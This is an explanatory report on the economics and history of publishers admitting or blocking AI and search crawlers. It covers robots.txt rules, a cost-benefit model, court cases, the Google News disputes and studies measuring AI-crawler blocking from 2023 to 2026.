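# How publishers' incentives to admit or block AI agents shape the open web

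## Why websites let automated visitors in, and when it pays to refuse

The open web is the part of the internet that anyone can read without an account or a fee. Programs called crawlers read it too, fetching pages automatically and in bulk. A publisher, in this report, is anyone who runs a website whose content or service others want, such as a newspaper, a shop, a forum or a blogger. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build the indexes they search to answer queries, and most publishers let them in for free because search engines sent them readers. AI companies now run crawlers too, but their systems tend to use the pages to answer readers directly, so fewer readers visit the sites. Many publishers have responded by refusing AI crawlers, charging them, or admitting them only for some uses. One publisher's choice rarely affects anyone else, but millions of these choices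 together determine how much of the web programs can still read and which operators' programs can read it.

### One request, from crawler to server

Before GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training material, fetches an article from a newspaper's site, it checks robots.txt, a public text file in which the site's owner lists which crawlers may fetch which paths. GPTBot looks for rules under its own name and, if there are none, for rules addressed to all crawlers. A compliant crawler won't fetch an article the owner has disallowed, and OpenAI tells site owners that its crawlers comply, but nothing forces them to. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

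If the rules allow it, GPTBot requests the article itself. The request carries a user-agent string, the name a program gives itself, which here includes "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the bot. A scraper can send a false string to pass itself off as GPTBot or, more usefully, as an ordinary browser. Operators who want site owners to believe the name therefore offer evidence that is harder to fake. Google, for example, lets owners check its crawlers by the internet address a request comes from and by the hostname registered to that address.

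The request often goes first to a content delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a site and its visitors. More than 20% of web domains are behind one such company, Cloudflare, according to *Your site, your rules*, a post Lee and Becker wrote for it. The network can compare the user-agent string with the sender's address and with the technical fingerprints of known scraping tools, and it can return a "403 Forbidden" error instead of the article. Some sites also test whether the visitor is human, for example with a CAPTCHA. If the request passes these checks, it reaches the newspaper's server, which returns the page.

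A publisher can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or it can enforce the refusal by having its server return a 403 error. Cloudflare (2025) compares robots.txt to the code of conduct posted at a community pool, which well-behaved swimmers follow. Blocking crawlers can also keep them from seeing the publisher's request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that a site that blocks its crawlers' IP addresses also stops them from reading robots.txt. Under the standard, a crawler that receives an error in the 400s for robots.txt may treat the whole site as open. A publisher that wants to use both methods therefore has to leave that file reachable.

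### What each kind of bot takes and gives back

A search crawler builds an index that its operator later uses to answer queries, usually with links to the sources. OAI-SearchBot does this for ChatGPT's search features. It copies a site's pages, and the links may bring the site readers in return. According to OpenAI, a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though the site can still appear as a navigational link.

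A training crawler, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collects pages to train or fine-tune an AI model. Someone who later benefits from a page's text through the model has no particular reason to visit the page. Anthropic treats a site's refusal as applying to its future material, which leaves open what happens to the pages ClaudeBot has already collected.

User-triggered agents differ from other automated visitors because each visit starts with a person's request. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question that requires it, and other agents operate a browser and fill in forms. The person may click through to the site, buy something, or never learn which site the agent used. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt governs these visits. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a user started the action, while Anthropic lets site owners use the file to block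 its equivalent, Claude-User.

Mixed-use crawlers collect pages for both search and AI training. The most important is Googlebot, and Lee and Becker put Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot in the same class. Googlebot collects material for every use at once, so a publisher that blocks it also loses its place in Google Search and the traffic that brings. Publishers can use a separate robots.txt name, Google-Extended, to keep pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models. But Liu (2026) points out in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that this does not keep them out of AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results. OpenAI has separately named crawlers for search and training, but if a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

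### Crawling in exchange for readers

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, describes an "implicit contract" in which publishers gave search engines access and search engines gave publishers traffic. It lasted because a list of links is a poor substitute for the pages themselves, so people still had to visit the publisher's site, where the publisher could show them advertisements or sell them something. These visits are called referrals, a term that now also covers human visits through links in AI answers.

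In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) judge that this bargain has broken down. They write for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two groups that campaign for open access to knowledge. Cloudflare's figures for June 2025 are consistent with their view. Google fetched about 14 pages per referral, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000, though visits from mobile apps may go unrecorded. These ratios don't count the readers who would have come to the site if the AI system had been unable to answer them.

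### One publisher's sum

A publisher deciding about one bot, over a month say, should admit it if

m(R − S) + F(p − c) > 0

where m is the revenue from one human visit, R the number of visits the bot sends, S the number of visits that refusing it would save, F the number of pages it fetches, p the payment per fetch and c the cost of serving one.

Suppose a publisher earns $0.02 per visit. A bot sends it 300 visits, but the operator's answers keep away 1,000 people who would otherwise have come, so the change in visit revenue is 0.02 × (300 − 1,000) = −$14.00. The bot also fetches 50,000 pages, which cost the site $0.00005 each to serve, and the operator pays nothing for them. That adds 50,000 × (0 − 0.00005) = −$2.50. Admitting the bot would lose the publisher $16.50 in total, so it blocks the bot.

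Most of that loss comes from lost readers, and the site would still lose $14.00 if bandwidth were free. The publisher would break even if it charged about $0.00033 per fetch (16.50 ÷ 50,000) or if referrals rose to 1,125, one for every 44 fetches. For a search engine that only lists links, S is close to zero, so 125 referrals are enough, one for every 400 fetches. Because that threshold is so low, few publishers needed to calculate whether to admit search engines.

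S is harder to measure than the other terms because it is the number of visits that never happened. A publisher can count fetches and referrals in its server logs and look up revenue and hosting costs in its accounts.

The formula's other terms are less fixed than they look. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models people who each have good private reasons to send an agent to browse for them, and finds that together they lower advertising prices and publishers' revenue, so m falls. In the model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), each creator's data improve the AI's output, so a payment that secures consent also strengthens a competitor, and raising p can raise S.

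Peyronnet models a similar choice but adds two things the formula lacks, a fixed cost of closing and other ways to earn, such as subscriptions and licences. In Peyronnet's numerical example, those alternatives pay more than search traffic, per unit of quality, once the answer engine keeps 40% of a page's value. No publisher closes until the engine keeps 70%, because before then the gain does not cover the cost of closing. The best publishers close first, since their alternatives are worth more and the cost of closing is the same for everyone. This is a theorem about a hypothetical web, but it gives a reason to expect a long delay before publishers start to refuse.

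### When a rival will answer instead

Refusing the bot often won't bring the 1,000 readers back, although the calculation so far assumes it will. If a rival site carries the same recipe or match report, the AI system answers from that site's page and the readers still stay away. For a publisher that blocks alone, S is then zero and the result is 0.02 × 300 − 2.50 = +$3.50, so the publisher admits the bot.

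Two such sites face the following choices. Each amount is one site's gain or loss compared with a month in which both refuse.

| | Rival refuses | Rival admits |
|---|---|---|
| This site refuses | $0 | −$20.00 |
| This site admits | −$16.50 | −$16.50 |

If both admit, each is $16.50 worse off than if both had refused, and yet neither can improve its position by changing course alone.

With these numbers, a site that could trust its rival to refuse would refuse too. That makes the situation slightly more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, as people in the trade call it, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does. It would become a true prisoner's dilemma if being the only site to admit the bot earned enough extra to come out ahead, for example through more than 1,125 referrals, some of them readers who used to go to the rival, or through an exclusive payment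 of more than $16.50. Trust is also harder to establish among a hundred sites than between two, because a single good substitute that stays open puts all the others in the right-hand column.

Ponsford (2026) reports in *The prisoner's dilemma* that Google has offered confidential AI deals to most of the larger British news publishers. Publishers agree at industry events that they should bargain together, but many sign deals in private. An unnamed adviser to publishers told Ponsford that a publisher that declines watches its competitor take the cash and the remaining traffic: "There is no upside to saying no." That is one anonymous source, but Liu's data fit the account. From August 31, 2026, Google let every site leave AI Overviews without a penalty in ordinary search. A week later, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers still appeared as sources in AI Overviews. Liu gives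 three possible explanations, which the data cannot separate: the sites may fear losing their place to a competitor, they may like the clicks, or they may be waiting for others to move.

S. Peyronnet argues for collective bargaining because one publisher adds so little to what an answer engine can read that its threat to leave is weak, whereas a joint exit would make the answers worse. British publishers have formed a coalition, SPUR, to write shared technical standards and a licensing framework. But the Reuters Institute notes that SPUR does not license on its members' behalf and they remain free to make their own deals, so the temptation to do so remains.

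### News sites, shops, forums and manuals

A news site earns m from advertisements and subscriptions, and a good summary gives readers much of what they would get from the article, so the industry as a whole loses many readers to AI answers. How many readers a single outlet can keep by refusing AI visitors depends on the story. Refusing keeps almost none for a report on a press conference that forty others covered, but many for the outlet's own investigation. Large news companies can also get p above zero. OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, for example, is reportedly worth more than $250 million (Leidig and Hyde, *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*). *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) finds that news publishers block AI crawlers substantially more often than retailers do.

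Retailers have less to fear from AI summaries, because a summary can't replace the goods they sell. If a visit is worth $0.50 to a shop, and a bot sends 300 visits while diverting 50, the shop gains $122.50 after the same crawling costs. Shops that advertise on ChatGPT also have to admit the crawler OpenAI uses to check their pages. But Liu counts Amazon among the sites that block AI crawlers.

A forum's members write its content, so when someone asks a chatbot instead, the forum loses a page view and perhaps a future post. But much of that content exists nowhere else, so no rival can supply it. S therefore stays high even for a forum that refuses alone, and AI companies have reason to pay it not to refuse. Google's deal with the forum site Reddit is reportedly worth $60 million a year, according to Leidig and Hyde. The sign of R − S is less certain, since Liu cites research in which AI Overviews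 raised activity in the Reddit communities they could cite.

A company that publishes a software manual still serves its customers when a chatbot answers their questions correctly, and it loses little or nothing from the missed visits. Cloudflare reports that some of its customers want AI bots on their developer documentation. The firm that hosts the manual may be less willing to admit them, because it pays for the bandwidth. *Web Data Diminishes* reports that Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for many open-source projects, received a $5,000 bandwidth bill after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes, and that it saved $1,500 a month by blocking AI crawlers. The bill works out to about $0.07 per gigabyte. At that rate, the $0.00005 in the worked example pays for a page of roughly 0.7 megabytes. A host like Read the Docs has little at stake in the first half of the formula,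 and as long as p is zero, the second half is a loss on every fetch.

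## 1994 to 2022: voluntary crawling rules and early refusals

The first publishers to complain about crawlers objected to the load on their servers, as Read the Docs did three decades later. According to *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), on The Web Robots Pages, some crawlers in 1993 and 1994, then called robots, swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others triggered scripts that took actions, such as recording a vote.

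Martijn Koster ran a website at the British firm Nexor. One robot went through the site so fast that the machine went down, Koster told the trade journalist Bingley about two years later. Servers of the time were easy to overwhelm. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) describes one that had run for weeks without trouble and then crashed after 170 requests in a row.

Before proposing robots.txt, Koster (1993) published advice for programmers, *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, which asked whether they really needed a robot. On February 25, 1994, Koster (1994) proposed robots.txt in *Important*, a message to a mailing list of web developers, as a "partial solution" that required no change to servers, browsers or protocols. By June 30, most robot writers on a dedicated mailing list had agreed on a text. Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most working robots either already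 followed it or soon would.

### Why crawler operators complied

Nobody enforced the agreement, as its text stated, but complying took robot operators little effort. A robot had to fetch one small file per site, and much of what sites excluded was useless to search engines. The sample file in the 1994 text excludes temporary pages and an "infinite virtual URL space", meaning a script that generates new links forever. A robot that entered one could keep fetching worthless pages indefinitely, so the file protected the robot as well as the server.

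Operators were also few enough to know one another. Koster kept a public list of active robots, and complaints went to a mailing list that the robots' authors read. In 1995 Koster wrote of "considerable public pressure for robots to comply". Refusals were rare. According to Bingley, Digital, the company behind the AltaVista search engine, found that fewer than 5% of sites had a robots.txt file. Some site owners didn't know what it was for, and Koster came across files containing the questions "Who are you? Why do you keep asking for this file?"

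By 2000 Yahoo, Google, Excite and AltaVista all appeared to respect the rules. Few refusals in those years denied an operator something it badly wanted, so this is weak evidence of what an operator will do when a refusal does.

### Reading a robots.txt file

Suppose a newspaper publishes this file:

```
# robots.txt for news.example
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /*.pdf$
Allow: /search/help

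User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line is a comment, which crawlers ignore. "User-agent: *" starts a group of rules for every crawler that the file doesn't name. The next line disallows every address whose path begins with "/search". This covers the search results, as the newspaper intended, but also a page called "/searchlight.html" that it may have forgotten. In "/*.pdf$", the asterisk stands for any run of characters and the dollar sign for the end of the address, so the rule disallows all PDF files. The "Allow" line makes an exception for the help page.

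The second group applies to GPTBot. "Disallow: /" closes the whole site, since every path begins with a slash, and "Allow: /press/" makes an exception for press releases.

A crawler that finds a group of rules under its own name, regardless of capitalization, follows only that group. Within a group, it applies the longest matching rule, whatever the order. If an "Allow" and a "Disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow "Allow". If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

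| Path | Unnamed crawler | GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| /sport/final.html | May fetch: no rule matches | May not: "/" matches |
| /search?q=rain | May not: "/search" matches | May not: "/" matches |
| /search/help | May fetch: 12 characters beat 7 | May not: "/" matches |
| /press/report.pdf | May not: the PDF rule matches | May fetch: 7 characters beat 1 |

The last row would surprise many site owners. GPTBot may fetch a PDF that other crawlers may not, because the rule against PDFs is in the group for those other crawlers.

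Robots.txt also doesn't let a publisher set rules by purpose, so a publisher can name a crawler but cannot say that it may crawl for search and not for training. The asterisk rule, which covers every crawler not listed by name, applies to a newly named crawler until the publisher learns of it and adds a specific rule.

### From custom to RFC 9309

The 1994 text had only "Disallow" and simple prefixes. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) explains that developers had interpreted the rules somewhat differently over 25 years because no standards body had adopted them. In July 2019, Koster and three Google employees submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The task force published the result as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

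Koster and colleagues settled the matching rules above and specified what a crawler should do when it can't fetch the file. If the server returns an error in the 400s, the crawler may treat the whole site as open, but after an error in the 500s it must treat the whole site as closed. It shouldn't rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours unless it can't reach the file.

The standard states that the rules don't authorize access. It also warns that listing a path in robots.txt makes the path public, which can reveal pages a publisher wants to hide. Owners who want to control access need a security measure, such as a password.

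### Shops and auction sites refuse

Some refusals in the 1990s concerned money. In June 1995 Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, an experimental agent that looked up the price of a CD at nine online record shops whenever a user asked. The shops noticed the agent visiting as often as 2,000 times a day, and several blocked it. Bingley reports that other shops wrote to Andersen asking to be included, and one rebuilt its interface so that each visit by the agent took a single connection. The shops that blocked it blamed the volume of requests, but a tool that ranks shops by price also gives the more expensive ones a reason to stay out.

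Koster argued in 1995 that people might accept a robot if everyone could use the data it gathered, but not necessarily one that worked for a single user.

eBay took its refusal to court. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, copied listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that buyers could search them all together. eBay would have accepted a search each time a Bidder's Edge user asked for one. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl everything in advance, which made its own site faster. When talks over a licence failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge sent its requests through other people's servers instead.

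In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop automated copying until trial. The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interference with movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The harm was slight. Bidder's Edge sent about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of eBay's total by eBay's count, and eBay could not point to any disruption they had caused. The court was mainly concerned that if it allowed one aggregator to crawl, others would follow, and together they could slow the site or bring it down. It also held that the owner of a public website may set conditions on access.

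eBay did not want to keep every aggregator out. WilmerHale's *Web Site Spidering May Constitute* (2000) notes that its legal actions had persuaded most of the major ones to sign licences. The threat of exclusion was already producing paid or conditional access 25 years before publishers tried the same with AI companies. The legal basis soon narrowed, however. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California held in *Intel v. Hamidi* that trespass to chattels requires actual or threatened injury to the property, which a light and careful crawler may never cause.

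### hiQ and LinkedIn

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn demanded in May 2017 that it stop, and hiQ sued. LinkedIn relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization".

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order requiring LinkedIn to give hiQ access while the case continued. The court reasoned that authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act matters only where a site restricts access, such as with a password, so someone who reads a public page after the owner has objected is probably not breaking that law. The judges also worried that letting companies like LinkedIn decide on any basis who may collect data that the companies don't own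 but display publicly could create "information monopolies". LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred automated visitors in general but made exceptions for some, including Google's search engine.

hiQ still lost in the end. In autumn 2022 the trial court found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited scraping and fake accounts, both of which hiQ had used. In their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ Labs and LinkedIn agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and the deletion of its data and code. Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, points out that these terms set no precedent, because the parties agreed on them and no judge ruled on them. American publishers came out of the case with a weak claim under the hacking law for public pages and a stronger one in contract,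 at least against a scraper that had accepted their terms.

### The Internet Archive stops following robots.txt

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps copies of old web pages and shows them through its Wayback Machine. For years it used robots.txt to decide what to collect and display. In late 2016 or early 2017 it stopped following robots.txt on US government and military sites, and in *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017), it announced that it was looking to do this more broadly. It would still consider removal requests sent by email.

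The Internet Archive argued that site owners wrote robots.txt files for search engines. An owner may exclude duplicate pages or large files to tidy up search results, but an archive wants the complete page. Expired sites were a worse problem. The Archive explained that when a domain lapsed and its new holder put up a robots.txt file that excluded all crawlers, the Wayback Machine also hid what the previous owner had published.

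inkdroid (2017), a blog, called the plan a step backwards and described robots.txt as an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. A reader who commented on the announcement had a more specific objection. Many sites had excluded the Archive's crawler by name while admitting others, and in those cases the owner's wishes were perfectly clear. The Archive's reasons cover rules addressed to all crawlers much better than rules addressed to itself. Its decision also showed that an operator with a respectable purpose could set the rules aside and suffer little beyond criticism.

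### Better terms for the largest search engines

LinkedIn's exception for Google was part of a wider pattern. *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2007) examined 7,593 websites in education, government, news and business, and collected 2,925 different robots.txt files. To score each named crawler, the researchers counted the sites that gave it more access than an unnamed one, subtracted the sites that gave it less, and divided by the number of files. If 12 files in 100 favour a crawler and 4 disfavour it, the score is 0.08.

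The crawlers of Google, Yahoo and MSN scored highest, and the scores correlated strongly with the search engines' market shares. The researchers warned of a "rich get richer" effect, in which popular engines gain access to pages that their rivals can't index and so become even more popular.

Publishers probably favoured some crawlers largely because their search engines already had large market shares, and a correlation can't establish that the favouritism caused those shares. A crawler needs to fetch about the same number of pages from a site whether its search engine has a thousand users or a billion, but only the large engine sends many readers back. A new engine without users can't send even the 125 visitors that would cover the crawling costs in the earlier worked example. A publisher can therefore have a sound reason to refuse its crawler without wishing to protect Google, although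 the refusals together do protect Google.

Some refusals also come from habit. *The googlebot monopoly*, a post on danluu.com, says that web developers commonly block everything except Googlebot by default, probably without meaning to shut out competing search engines. A 2021 update adds that some of those competitors reportedly ignore such rules. Overly broad refusals may therefore have weakened the convention for publishers who deliberately blocked crawlers.

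### Two attempts to make Google News pay

German publishers found in 2014 that Google seldom needs any particular publisher, though it may need publishers in general. A law in force since August 2013 let them charge search engines for showing more than very short extracts of their articles. A group that included Axel Springer, owner of the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, demanded payment. Google replied that it would show only headlines and links for any publisher that did not let it use extracts for free.

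For about two weeks, Springer refused to let Google show extracts from four of its sites for free, while its competitors' extracts stayed in the results. It then announced that visits from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and from Google News by 80%, and gave Google a free licence. Springer had an interest in showing how powerful Google was, and it chose the sites and the period. But the loss was probably not trivial, since Springer gave up a claim it had lobbied for.

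Spain's law prevented that kind of retreat because, from January 2015, it would give publishers a right to payment that they could not waive, so none could undercut the others by offering extracts for free. Google closed Google News in Spain on December 16, 2014, saying that the service carried no advertising and made no money. The law kept the publishers united, but their extracts were worth too little to Google for it to pay. Google News returned to Spain only in 2022, after a new law allowed publishers to make individual agreements.

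### What the Spanish closure did to traffic

The closure let economists measure R − S from the earlier formula, the visits an intermediary sends minus the visits it keeps away.

In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) compared the browsing of Spanish Google News users with that of a synthetic control group of non-users with similar reading habits. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20% less news overall, counting Google News itself, and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large publishers' total traffic did not change significantly. Readers replaced some of what they had read, but they read less breaking news and less news of the kind their favourite outlets covered poorly.

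*What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) studied news outlets rather than readers. It compared the change in daily visits at Spanish outlets with the change over the same period at outlets that the closure did not affect. Visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14% relative to the unaffected outlets, and by more at smaller outlets. In Germany, the study found no significant effect across all the outlets that had refused Google a free licence, but an 8% fall at Springer's outlets. Springer's own much larger percentages are compatible with this result because they covered only visits that came through Google.

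The Spanish results differ more than they appear to, because Athey and colleagues' 10% applies only to people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's range covers all visits. The loss across all readers in the first study must therefore have been smaller than 10%. Part of the gap may come from averaging over outlets, which gives a small site as much weight as a national newspaper. Both studies still find that Google News brought publishers more readers than it took (R was larger than S).

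That sign may not hold for AI answers. Google News showed a headline and a sentence or two, so readers had to click for the full story. An AI answer can give them the story itself, which raises S and lowers R. The closure also removed Google News for every Spanish publisher at once. When only one publisher blocks an AI crawler, its rivals still appear in the answers, so its position is closer to Springer's than to that of the Spanish publishers. The finding about size seems more likely to apply to AI answers, because readers already know how to reach a large newspaper but often discover a small one through an intermediary.

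### HTTP 402 and the failure of micropayments

Publishers could also have charged for each page. The web's designers allowed for this in the early 1990s by assigning the number 402 to a "Payment Required" response. In an early draft, the server would list the ways it accepted payment, and the browser would try again with an offer to pay. The designers never worked out the details, and the 1997 specification of HTTP/1.1, which became the dominant version of the web's protocol, only reserved the number for future use.

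Card payments were impractical because each carried a fixed fee of some tens of cents, far more than the price of a one-cent page. Several companies built cheaper systems. Digital designed Millicent for prices below a cent, and DigiCash sold an electronic form of cash. But few sites accepted these systems and few readers had installed the software, so neither group had much reason to adopt them. Other publishers were also giving similar articles away and selling advertisements. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

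In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo argued that better technology would not have been enough to make micropayments work, because a buyer still has to decide whether a thing is worth its price, and that effort doesn't shrink along with the price. The decision takes thought because buyers are unsure what they can afford over the coming weeks and can't fully judge a product in advance. Suppose a reader values an hour at $20 and takes three seconds to decide on a one-cent article. Those three seconds are worth about 1.7 cents, more than the price of the article. Subscriptions avoid this problem because readers decide only once a month.

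The objection is much weaker when the buyer is a crawler. Its operator can set a price limit once and apply it to millions of pages, so HTTP 402 suits the crawlers that began to receive it in 2025 better than it suited human readers in 1997. But the crawler must still usually pay before it can tell whether the page is any good, which is one of the difficulties Szabo raised.

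## 2023 to 2026: how blocking of AI crawlers spread

Publishers could not single out OpenAI's training crawler to block it until August 7, 2023, when OpenAI published its name, GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it. Google introduced the name Google-Extended on September 28. Robots.txt has no rules based on purpose, but separate names for separate purposes let publishers allow some uses and refuse others.

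Many site owners reacted within weeks. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* counts the sites that mentioned GPTBot in their robots.txt files, using data from HTTP Archive, which tests millions of websites each month. The number rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August 2023 and reached 578,000 by November. Site owners were slower to notice other companies' crawlers. ClaudeBot first appeared in robots.txt files in December 2023, on only 2,382 sites.

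### News sites refuse first

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, checked archived robots.txt files from the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% blocked OpenAI and 24% blocked the name Google uses for AI in these files. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines that began in print blocked OpenAI more often (57%) than outlets that began online (31%).

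Almost every site that blocked Google-Extended, the robots.txt name for Google's AI uses, also blocked OpenAI, but half of the sites that blocked OpenAI did not block Google-Extended. This may have been because ChatGPT was better known and OpenAI had announced its crawler first. The institute also suggests that publishers feared losing their place in Google's search results, even though blocking Google-Extended does not affect search ranking.

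### How much training text the refusals covered

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured restrictions by amount of text as well as by number of sites, because a large newspaper's refusal puts far more text out of reach than a small blog's. The study covered C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text drawn from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives away the results. It used past robots.txt files from about 14,000 of the websites in these collections, including the roughly 4,000 largest sources and 10,000 chosen at random. It counted text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and treated a token as restricted if its site had closed itself entirely to at least one of seven organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

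In mid-2023, restrictions on AI crawlers covered about 1% of all tokens. By April 2024, they covered 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, they covered 20% to 33% of tokens, up from less than 3% a year earlier, and nearly 45% for news sites in that group.

These percentages measure what a crawler that obeys sites' restrictions could no longer collect afresh. Existing copies, including C4 itself, which dates from 2019, were unaffected. The percentages also overstate the loss to most individual companies, especially those with little-known crawlers, because a site counted if it refused any one of the seven. On C4's largest sources, OpenAI had lost access to 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic to 13.3%, Meta to 4.1% and Google's search crawler to 1.0%.

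Longpre and colleagues also read the sites' terms of service, which restricted crawling for 45% of the tokens in C4. The terms often contradicted the sites' robots.txt files, and most crawlers ignore terms of service.

### Growth since 2024

Blocking continued to spread among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined more than 3,000 news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable. The share that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among sites the service rates as sources of misinformation, the share was 9.1%.

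Rates for the web as a whole are much lower. According to HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), 4.5% of desktop sites named GPTBot in robots.txt in 2025, up from 2.9% in 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot in robots.txt in September 2025.

Two counts from 2026 show how much blocking depends on the kind of site. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the *Financial Times*, read the files of 70 large publishers on July 14 and found that 39 blocked GPTBot. It picked the publishers to illustrate a range of practices, so the figure doesn't describe the news industry as a whole. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, drew a random sample of 600 business-software and financial startups and fixed their method before collecting the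 data. On October 7, they could assess 569 of the sites, of which 18 blocked a training crawler and 467 named no AI crawler. Although the researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, their low figure is plausible because startups have websites mainly so that people can find them.

Some sites have also removed their blocks on AI crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. Among the most popular of these, the share blocking at least one AI crawler levelled off at 12% to 14% and then dipped, whereas Longpre and colleagues had forecast a steady rise. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had signed licences with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Liu and colleagues also estimate that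 the software behind *Consent in Crisis* misread about 10% of robots.txt files, an error that Longpre's team has since corrected.

### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Date | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | End of 2023 | 150 leading news sources | Blocks OpenAI, by name or with all crawlers | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | 2,551 of the most popular sites | Blocks any AI crawler by name | 12–14% |
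| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Reliable news sites | Blocks any of 63 AI crawlers | Nearly 60% |
| HTTP Archive | 2025 | Millions of sites of all kinds | Names GPTBot for any reason | 4.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites | Blocks GPTBot | 10.6% |
| FT Strategies | July 2026 | 70 large publishers | Blocks GPTBot | 56% |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | Blocks any training crawler | 3.2% |

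Most of the variation between estimates comes from the choice of sites, but definitions matter too. Some sites' files name a crawler without blocking it. Among the startups, 98 files name GPTBot, but only 11 sites block it. The difference is small on popular sites, where nearly all the AI rules refuse access, according to HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*. Results also depend on whether a study counts sites that block one particular crawler or any AI crawler. In the FT Strategies sample, 57 publishers fully block at least one AI crawler, while 39 block GPTBot.

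Wildcard rules (those under "User-agent: *") cause the largest disagreement between the counts. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular landing pages in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026). It reports that 12.7% of the sites refuse an AI crawler by name and that another 27.2% refuse all crawlers through a wildcard. Liu and colleagues found such blanket rules on fewer than 2% of their popular sites, and only 4.0% of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's million sites shut out Googlebot. Zyte may have included wildcard rules that close only part of a site. Its 12.7% figure is much closer to the other counts than its total of four in 10.

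In July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow every crawler, so a study that counts only sites that block AI crawlers by name would miss it. Google, which was already paying Reddit for access, continued to show new posts in its search results. Microsoft said that Bing had stopped crawling the site because of the new file. Reddit said it had been talking to several search companies, some of which would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI.

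Sites can also turn crawlers away at the server without mentioning them in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first with the user-agent string of an ordinary browser and then with those of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14% served the browser but refused the crawlers, and only 2% of those sites also disallowed the crawlers in robots.txt. Counts based on robots.txt may therefore leave out about as many refusals on popular sites as they include. But some of these servers probably refuse anything that calls itself a bot. TollBit, which sells a way to charge AI bots, reports in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that the number of sites that block or redirect them at the server rose 336% in one year. An increase that large suggests that few sites did this at first.

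### Who refuses, and why

Popular sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the top thousand sites block GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. Blocking also varies by type of content, with more than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocking GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites. Zyte found rules blocking crawlers by name on 64% of the newspaper sites it checked and on none of the market research sites.

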